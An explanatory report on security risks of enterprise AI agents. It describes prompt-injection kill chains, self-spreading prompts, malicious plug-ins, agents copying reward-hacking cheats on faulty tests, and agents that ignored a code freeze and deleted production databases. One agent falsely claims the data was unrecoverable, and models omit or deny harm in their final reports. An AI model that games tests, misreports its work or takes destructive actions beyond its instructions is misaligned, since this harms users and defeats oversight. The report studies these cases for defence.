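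Attackers have since reached far more companies this way. Netzwoche's *Hacker erbeuten mit gefälschter KI-Bibliothek Anmeldedaten bekannter Grosskonzerne* (2026) reported that hackers used a manipulated version of LiteLLM, a software library for AI programs, to access company data. The attack affected almost 2,500 organisations, and the data later leaked included login credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied popular skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and later inserted code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though the number of victims is probably much smaller. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, November 2026) reported a malicious extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension collected information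 about the user's computer and tried to open a remote connection to it.

An ordinary flaw in a shared component can also be dangerous. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers used a flaw in the server to compromise 56 customer projects and remained undetected for eight days. They read customers' session tokens through the server, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, and a second attack followed on the night before 12 November. Customers who had connected an assistant had to replace their keys and passwords, although the flaw was in the server and not in their assistants.

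### The promptware kill chain

Security specialists use the term "kill chain" for the stages that take an attacker from entry to damage. Brodt and colleagues applied it in January 2026 to what they call promptware, meaning prompts that work like malware. Their chain has seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
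3. **Reconnaissance:** the manipulated agent finds out what data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond the session.
5. **Command and control:** the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, users or systems.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent steals data, moves money or does other harm.

An attack can skip stages. Of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues collected, at least 21 went through four or five stages, and none went through more.

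| Period | Incidents and studies | Persistence | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 17 | 11 |

Six attacks reached both stages. The increase since 2023 shows that researchers can now do more with an injection, but the collection consists of prominent cases, so it can't show how often such attacks happen.

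The persistence and lateral movement categories are also fairly broad. In nine of the 17 persistent attacks, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the text stayed in a mailbox, document or database until the agent retrieved it. Only six got into memory or other stored material that the application loads regardless of what the user asks. Brodt and colleagues attribute four of the 11 cases of lateral movement to an agent's misuse of its permissions, which doesn't require the instruction to copy itself.

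Most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by researchers. The only financial loss with a stated amount dates from November 2024, when somebody talked an AI agent called Freysa into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That attack did not persist or spread. Brodt and colleagues name no victims of the 11 attacks that spread. The LiteLLM and Mittwald attacks had many victims, but the attackers relied on altered code and a software flaw. So far, companies have suffered more from bad components than from instructions that pass between agents.

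### Self-replicating prompts and the size of an outbreak

The first experiments with prompts that copy themselves date from 2024. In March, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. The assistant stored an email containing malicious instructions, later retrieved it while writing a reply, and copied the instructions into that reply. The recipient's assistant could then do the same. In October, Prompt Infection showed instructions spreading between agents within one system. Both experiments showed that prompts could replicate themselves, but the models they used are now old.

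Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many new cases each case causes. Suppose eight agents read every infected output, and each has a 20% chance of following the instruction and producing an infected output of its own. Each case then causes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 more on average. Over three generations, the expected number of further cases is

1.6 + 1.6² + 1.6³ = 1.6 + 2.56 + 4.10 ≈ 8.3.

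| Readers of each output | Chance per reader | New cases per case | Further cases over three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 84.0 |

An outbreak eventually dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. With eight readers, each reader's chance of passing the instruction on has to be below 12.5%, so a company doesn't need perfect defences to stop the spread. Even above that threshold, an outbreak can end by chance. At 1.6 new cases per case, or a 20% chance per reader, there is a 17% chance that none of the first eight readers passes the instruction on (0.8⁸), and about a 30% chance that the outbreak eventually ends by itself.

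The calculation assumes that each output reaches eight uninfected readers, that each reader has the same independent chance of infection, and that nobody intervenes. A company with 20 agents would soon run out of new readers. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so an output may often infect either none of its readers or all eight. The 20% is an illustration, and the real figure depends on the model and the message.

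In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues used an automated search to find messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. They then gave one of six coding agents such an idea and let it message the others. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash was susceptible to a message about AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were immune. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

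When the first agent could reach the others only through a single intermediary, the ideas also mostly failed to get past it. Assuming a constant 20% per generation may therefore be too pessimistic for a company whose agents work in a chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

That result is less reassuring for a wrong account number. An agent can refuse to promote a strange idea, but it has no obvious reason to reject what looks like an ordinary fact from the company's own database. The chance that each reader passes on the wrong number may be far above 20%, whether a criminal entered it deliberately or a clerk entered it by mistake.

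### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other when nobody is attacking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returned the wrong answer just for that test, but there was no other way to pass it.

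When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work, in which an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

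Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it.

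Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Agents didn't always keep cheating on later problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

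These experiments don't measure how well an attack spreads, because no outsider tried to take over the agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But the results suggest that a company should check work before it enters a shared record. Vaid did not test office agents, but if they behave similarly, marking a supplier's new bank details as approved could make other agents less likely to question them. A later note that the approval was a mistake might then only partly undo this.

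### Comparison with a hijacked employee account

Phishing spreads inside companies too. At a 1.4% click rate, the 600 emails sent from one employee's account in Microsoft's energy-sector case would produce about eight clicks, and people probably click more often on a message from someone they know. A hijacked account can therefore cause more than one new case on average, as an infected agent can.

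| | Hijacked employee account | Manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on when each recipient opens the message | Seconds if another agent is waiting for the output, or weeks if the text sits in memory |
| Human steps | Each new victim has to click and usually sign in | None, unless the company requires approval |
| Traces | Unfamiliar sign-in addresses, new inbox rules, a burst of sent mail | Tool calls from the usual account, altered notes and records |
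| Clean-up | Revoke sessions, delete the rules, warn the recipients | Find and correct every copy of the text or number |

An attacker can spread a bad instruction faster through connected agents than through a hijacked account, because no person has to act at each step. If a person must approve each hand-off, the instruction spreads no faster than that person works. A hijacked account leaves clearer signs of a break-in, but its owner may not see them. In Microsoft's case, the attackers deleted the replies. A manipulated agent can leave a more complete record, because every copy of the false number is in a file or log, but someone has to know what to search for.

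An attack on an AI agent can also lead to phishing. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls an AI email assistant can send phishing messages from the user's real account in the user's writing style. In an August 2025 demonstration called IdentityMesh, instructions on a developers' website led Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to take data from the user's Gmail and send phishing messages. The next victim is then a person, and checking the sender's address doesn't help because the address is genuine.

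### Protecting memory, hand-offs and components

The surest way to keep a false account number out of memory is not to store account numbers there. The supplier agent could save only a note that an update is pending and look up the number in the supplier database each time, so the company would have one entry to protect and correct. For other facts, Brodt and colleagues suggest asking the user before the agent writes anything to long-term memory. A company can also clear the memory regularly, which shortens an attack but also deletes useful notes.

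At a hand-off, the payments agent needs a record that the account number came from an outsider's email. Data-flow labels like those of multi-CaMeL would provide it. AppOmni recommends supervised operation for tools that change records or send email, and separate teams for agents with different duties. If the agents in the ServiceNow test had been on separate teams, the sorting agent couldn't have recruited the record-changing agent.

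Software can also compare what an agent reads with what it writes, and block messages that repeat instructions the agent has read. Brodt and colleagues consider this easy to install, but it works only after the first agent is infected, and attackers can rephrase the copies. It wouldn't stop a wrong account number from spreading, because agents are supposed to copy account numbers. When a company finds a bad entry, Vaid's results are a reason to delete it from the shared record instead of just marking it as rejected, though Vaid has not yet tested whether deletion works better.

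A company can approve an exact version of a shared component and refuse automatic updates. A company that had fixed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the change that stole email. But fixing a component's version may not fix the versions of the packages it relies on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that the security company Corelight set up an MCP server to run one fixed release and found that it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, because the launcher downloaded current versions of those packages. Of 35 MCP servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had installation instructions that allowed the same problem.

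Corelight then froze five servers completely, including every supporting package. They started 457 times over the next two weeks without any change. But frozen software also misses security fixes, so someone has to check the frozen components for known flaws and approve each update. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

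Companies can't leave this checking to the marketplaces. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed MCP servers. Coding agents may also choose components without asking. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents installing abandoned servers that appear in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody will fix. A list of approved versions protects a company only if its agents can't install anything else.

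## Harm from agents that nobody attacked

An agent can misdirect a payment by copying an account number from the wrong invoice, just as it can by following a fraudulent email. Such a payment is an erroneous command, meaning an action within the agent's permissions that its user would not have wanted. An action can still be an erroneous command if the user approved it without understanding what it would do.

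If one of the manufacturer's payments goes to the wrong account, the supplier record may look the same whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | In the supplier database | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An outsider's email leads the agent to enter the attacker's number | Stopping untrusted text from triggering the change |
| Software fault | A bug in the editing tool drops a digit from the number | Correcting the code |
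| Employee's slip | A clerk types another supplier's number | A second person's check |
| Erroneous command | The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and changes the wrong record | Narrower permissions, a clear warning or an approval step |

A software fault usually recurs when the program receives the same input, but a model's output may vary even when the input doesn't, so rerunning an agent's task can't establish why it went wrong. It is also hard to tell an agent's mistaken command from an employee's, because an employee usually gave the agent its task and permissions.

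### Replit's deletion of a production database

Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using its agent to build an app for SaaStr, his online community for software entrepreneurs. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

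The app kept development and live data in a single database, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. The agent needed permission to change the database for its development work, so it could also change the live records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction many times. But the freeze was only text that the model read, and it did not change the agent's permissions. Lemkin concluded that users could not enforce a freeze on such services, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

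The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had deleted the data because it panicked when its queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025), but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of why it took them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and promised to separate the development and production databases. Under Replit's current design, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a copy. But publishing the app still applies some changes from the development database to the production one, such as the removal of a column. Replit flags changes that could delete data and applies them only after the user approves.

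### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. The work relied on Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how the agent came to delete a different project, the DataTalks.Club course platform.

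Grigorev had put both projects under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. The state file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then fetched the state file.

The agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed finishing the clean-up with Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything the state file lists. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. But the old file listed the course platform, so the command deleted its database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work.

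Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had paid for a higher level of support to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. The new safeguards include backups outside Terraform's control and a daily test that restores one of them. Agents are no longer allowed to run Terraform commands.

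Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the shared setup and the agent's replacement of the state file. Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too much on the agent. The deletion still counts as an erroneous command, because the agent chose the command and Grigorev wanted to remove only the duplicates. However, earlier human decisions made the deletion possible and gave it a large blast radius.

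### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

An account such as Grigorev's can give a cause, but it can't rule out that the same harm would have happened without that cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with a system called ROGUE-AI. It rebuilds a reported incident offline, creates a control that is identical except that it lacks the blamed cause, and runs agents on both.

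In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair, as programmers normally do, wipes the database's 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

If h is the harm and H is the hazard, meaning the part of the environment that the report blames, the effect on a model M is

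τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

The notation do(H) means that the experimenters introduced the hazard themselves. The effect is the difference between how often a model wipes the records with the shared database and how often it does so without it. In the experiment, the models together wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs, an effect of about 50 percentage points. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.6 Luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further runs.

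The incident and control versions must differ only in the hazard for the comparison to work. To check this before testing any model, Wang and colleagues ran a deliberately reckless script through both. The script had to cause the harm in the incident version and never in the control. They then used ordinary code to check the files, database rows and sent mail for harm done by each agent. The agents' own reports were too unreliable for this. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

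AI agents collected reports of 253 incidents and built most of the replications, and a model from a different developer reviewed each replication. This process produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 each.

### How often models repeated the mistakes

Five models each ran every replication three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and at most 1% of control runs, so the hazards blamed for the incidents account for nearly all of the harm.

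| Share of incident runs with harm | All replications | No attacker | Any attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did harm more often without an attacker than under prompt injection, though for DeepSeek the gap was one point. Across all kinds of attack, however, three of the five did slightly or clearly more harm with an attacker, mostly because agents installed malicious tools at the user's request and followed the tools' instructions. The injection replications also used attacks that were already public, so developers had had time to respond. Attackers who adapt to a model do much better, as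 in the public injection competition.

Wang and colleagues report that 89% of their 108 replications succeeded, but that figure includes older models and later revisions. In the main runs, 57 replications, or about 53%, succeeded with the five models. Of the other 51, 23 succeeded unchanged on older or weaker models, and 16 succeeded after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The remaining 12, including EchoLeak, never succeeded.

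Newer models may therefore no longer make some of the reported mistakes. In one incident, an agent got the unit of a cryptocurrency amount wrong and sent away about $441,000. None of the five models repeated this mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is newer than Sonnet 4.6, caused harm in 12% of its incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models. The study did not test the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so its rates may overstate the risk from an agent that uses one.

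Other mistakes remain common. In one replication of a destructive action, the user's photos and documents had moved to Apple's cloud, leaving empty placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues also ran this test on two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, and both destroyed the files in all three runs. Neither product did any harm in nine other replications.

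Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. A company can therefore expect to reduce harm more by removing a hazard, such as a shared database, than by switching between models like these five.

### Who was behind the reported incidents

ROGUE-AI catalogues incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Wang and colleagues checked 253 records against original sources and corrected 76. Two records contradicted their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues kept the 199 verified incidents in which an agent's own choice caused the harm and that they could reproduce without training a model.

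| Source of the incident | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | **62** | 2 |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated | 89 | 1 | **76** |
| Developers' own tests and reports on attack campaigns | 38 | 27 | 4 |
| Total | 199 | 90 | 82 |

Most of the harm that companies and users reported came from agents doing ordinary work, although researchers mainly look for prompt injection. The agents most often acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder (23 incidents), or took a drastic step that would normally need a person's confirmation (21). In only seven incidents did an agent break an explicit instruction, as in Lemkin's case. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases.

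An agent can also cause harm when it loses an instruction. One user told an assistant called OpenClaw to only suggest which emails to delete. The conversation grew so long that the program condensed it, and the shorter version left out the instruction. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. These totals include developers' tests, so not all of the rise reflects harm to customers. For example, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. More companies used agents during this period, and the press took more interest in agents' failures, so the catalogue can't show whether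 an individual agent became more or less likely to do harm.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The catalogue contains only public reports, and a deleted database is much easier to notice than a stolen file. Many injections are designed to stay hidden from the user, so a company that has lost data this way may not know it. For injection to have caused as many harmful incidents as unattacked agents, its incidents would have to be 31 times less likely to become public (62 ÷ 2). That is a large gap, but nobody knows how many injections succeed unnoticed. Companies also have reasons to keep an agent's mistakes private, which lowers the count for unattacked agents.

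AI models assigned the causes. One of the researchers checked 30 random incidents and agreed with all the labels. Another model relabelled the 72 real incidents without seeing the first answers, and it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the cause in 55. Even if the first labels had missed an attacker in all six cases where the two disagreed, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had none. The ranking of causes is less certain because there was more disagreement about causes.

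A more serious gap for most companies is that only 17 of the 199 incidents involved enterprise agents, such as assistants that search company mail and customer records. Untrusted instructions caused 15 of those 17. Coding agents account for 67 incidents, including 21 of the 25 in which an agent acted on the wrong target. The evidence about harm without an attacker comes largely from programmers, who often give agents a command line and tend to discuss failures in public. It is little help in estimating how often an office agent makes a mistake such as changing the wrong supplier's record.

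The replications are limited because they use invented data and simulated services, and because public reports often leave out the conversation that led to the mistake. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records alone, the total harm was similar, but the two versions matched on whether the incident repeated in only six of the 11. The pattern across many replications is therefore more reliable than any single one.

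### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues also tried to find out why the agents took the harmful step. They started with replications in which a model had done harm in at least two of three runs, then changed one thing at a time. Some changes added a note to the output of each tool the agent used.

| Change | Share of runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
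| A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| A note that named only the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that named the hazard and its consequence | **2–62%** |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit version, the full warning stated that the tests drop the production database. With such warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 runs. Repeating the rule helped much less, probably because the agents didn't connect it with the step they were about to take. An agent told not to change production data may still run a test that changes it if the agent hasn't worked out what the test does.

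The transcripts support this explanation. A second model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that the agent never named the hazard before acting. Yet in 64 of those runs, a tool had already returned output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero.

Wang and colleagues then returned to the first harmful step in 208 runs and let the same model choose again, each time with one change to what it had read. In 118 runs, at least one change substantially reduced the harm. In most of those 118, the user's task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But in 42 of the 208 runs, the agent went ahead even when a warning came immediately before the step, so a warning can't replace a technical limit. This is especially true for weaker models, as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of the 42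 runs.

The warnings also drew on knowledge of what had already gone wrong, whereas a company can't warn its agents about a hazard it hasn't noticed. It can still make its tools calculate the consequences of an action. A deletion tool could return the number of live records it is about to remove, and a payment tool could flag an amount that is a hundred times the supplier's usual invoice.

### Keeping agents away from live data

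Separate production credentials remove some hazards completely. If an agent's account can open only a development database, no command run from that account can delete live records. Wang and colleagues recommend this arrangement, and Replit adopted it after Lemkin's loss. Grigorev is considering separate Amazon accounts for development and production. This would also have prevented the deletion if the course platform had been in an account the agent couldn't reach.

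This works well for programming, where an agent can do most of its work on a copy, but less well for the manufacturer's supplier agent, whose job is to change live records. A company can let such an agent propose changes in a separate table and have other software apply them, but a person or another program then has to decide which changes are correct.

If an agent must work on live data, the company can at least make the agent's actions reversible. The agent could mark a supplier as inactive instead of deleting the record, and the database could keep every earlier account number. Backups must be kept where the agent can't delete them, because in Grigorev's case the same command deleted the database and its automatic backups. Payments are harder to reverse, since the bank may be unable to recover the money.

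### Four kinds of defence

Wang and colleagues tested defences proposed by the original reports or the vendors. They also tested variants that presented the same harmful action in a different form, to see whether the defences relied on superficial features. The table shows totals across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs when the action took a different form |
|---|---|---|
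| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions or spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Checks on tools often failed because they covered only the expected form of an action. For instance, one check blocked a list of addresses on a website, but an agent fetched the same data from an address that wasn't on the list. More precise checks can prevent harm. When a tool's description changed after the user had approved it, agents caused harm in 15 of 16 runs if the approval applied only to the tool's name. They caused no harm in 16 runs if the software compared the full description with the approved one before each call.

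Data-flow tracking, which labels data by its origin, did well in both columns. It is less effective against mistakes like Grigorev's, because the state file came from the owner's own computer and a system that treats only outside sources as untrusted would have accepted it.

Asking the user for confirmation prevented all harm, but the user in these tests was a program that approved only actions the task required. Unlike a person, it never got tired and always knew the task. The effect on task completion varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, while the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. The tasks in the two groups differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how confirmation affects completion.

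### How carefully people check an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

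Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, which probably made them less careful than an employee on a live system. The fall during long sessions is harder to explain this way, because the environment stayed the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

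People outside the software industry did better in a different test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Some of the seven may have been welcome, since 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. They allowed 32% of the other six, including posting publicly that the user was away and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

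Yan also let some participants set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Setting rules therefore gave less protection than being asked to approve every action, perhaps because participants felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test that explanation. A company that writes the rules itself could forbid the dangerous actions.

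Programmers say they are more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete data or to gain higher privileges, which suggests that companies should require approval only for such actions.

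Some users stop reading requests and turn on a setting that approves everything, which users call "YOLO mode". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request had not given enough information to judge, for example because it showed a routine command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

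Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the relevant facts are missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that these facts may lie outside the action itself, such as where a piece of data came from. It proposes showing users the data's history in a form they can check. Grigorev knew that the agent was about to run the destroy command and agreed to it. A list of what the command would delete, including the course database, might have changed the decision.

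Companies can also ask people to approve an agent's plan before it starts work. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting, compared with 3% of individual requests. The rejections suggest that people do read plans, though many may have concerned the plan's quality and not its safety. The manufacturer's manager could approve a plan to merge 12 duplicate supplier records, with the names and account numbers side by side, instead of clicking through 12 deletions. The agent would then need further approval only to depart from the plan.

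## Has enterprise risk moved from user mistakes to agent permissions?

When a manager approves an agent's plan without reading it, the mistake is the manager's, but the agent's permissions limit what it can cost. The claim that enterprise risk is moving from user mistakes to the misuse of agent permissions has three premises and a conclusion:

- **Access:** agents hold a growing share of the access to company systems.
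- **Misdirection:** an outsider's text or an agent's own error can turn that access to harmful ends.
- **Limits:** the agent's permissions limit the harm, and a person's judgment no longer does.
- **Conclusion:** user mistakes therefore matter less than they used to.

The conclusion that risk has moved away from user mistakes could mean that these mistakes now cause a smaller share of a company's losses, or that they cause smaller losses. Even if all three premises are true, they support only the first meaning, because a new source of loss does not reduce the losses from phishing.

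### Two annual breach reports

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers, supply the cases, and Verizon converts them to a common format. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) presents this year's results from the company's yearly study of breached organisations, which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts.

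| | Verizon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Case records from many contributors | Interviews about breached organisations |
| Sample | Over 22,000 breaches | 602 organisations |
| Period | 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Most common way in | Software flaws (31%) | Phishing |
| Phishing as first access | 16% | First place for the fourth year running |
| AI systems as targets | No separate category | More than 20% of organisations |

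The Verizon and IBM studies disagree about how attackers most often get in, probably because they collect different cases. Verizon now gathers cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often exploit one flaw at many companies. The breaches IBM studied each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives phishing's ranking in the IBM study.

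In Verizon's data, 62% of breaches involved a "human element", up from 60% a year earlier, a change too small to mean much. The category includes more than user mistakes. For example, an attacker may get an employee's password from a leak at another company, and the employee may have done nothing wrong. In the 2025 edition, as reproduced by DomainTools, the main components were credential abuse (32%), social actions such as phishing (23%), errors (14%) and interaction with malware (7%), with some overlap. In the 2026 edition, social actions played a part in 21% of breaches.

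Verizon also reports that employees' median click rate in simulated attacks was 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% across 35 campaigns by phone call or text message. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from so few campaigns. A company can't use either rate to predict how its staff would respond to a well-chosen message, since employees in the UC San Diego Health trial clicked on about 12% of the emails.

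These figures describe a period when companies had fewer agents. About two-thirds of the incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue date from 2026, after the period Verizon's data cover. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data predate the latest advances in AI models.

### How much access agents hold

Companies are giving agents more access. IBM found that half of the breached organisations had deployed agents to hunt for threats or to respond to and contain attacks. IBM warns that agents' accounts often have elevated privileges, yet fewer than half of organisations actively secure their non-human accounts. The same trend seems to appear in the survey in which 70% of organisations let AI act without approvals they had required a year earlier.

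Figures on AI use are weaker evidence. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, but it counts anyone who opens an AI service at least once every 15 days as a regular user. That can include people who only ask a chatbot to improve a paragraph, which doesn't give it permission to change company records.

Neither study measures the share of access that agents hold, which would depend on whether one counted accounts or changes. Suppose four employees can edit the manufacturer's supplier records and the company adds an agent with its own account. The agent then holds one of the five accounts with that permission, but it might make 90% of the changes. The four employees can still edit every record, so a phisher who takes over one of their accounts can do as much damage as before.

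### Misdirected agents and compromised plug-ins

Attacks such as EchoLeak and accidents such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database are strong evidence that text and error can misdirect agents. In IBM's study, prompt injection attacks cost organisations an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, but an average cost does not show how common such attacks were.

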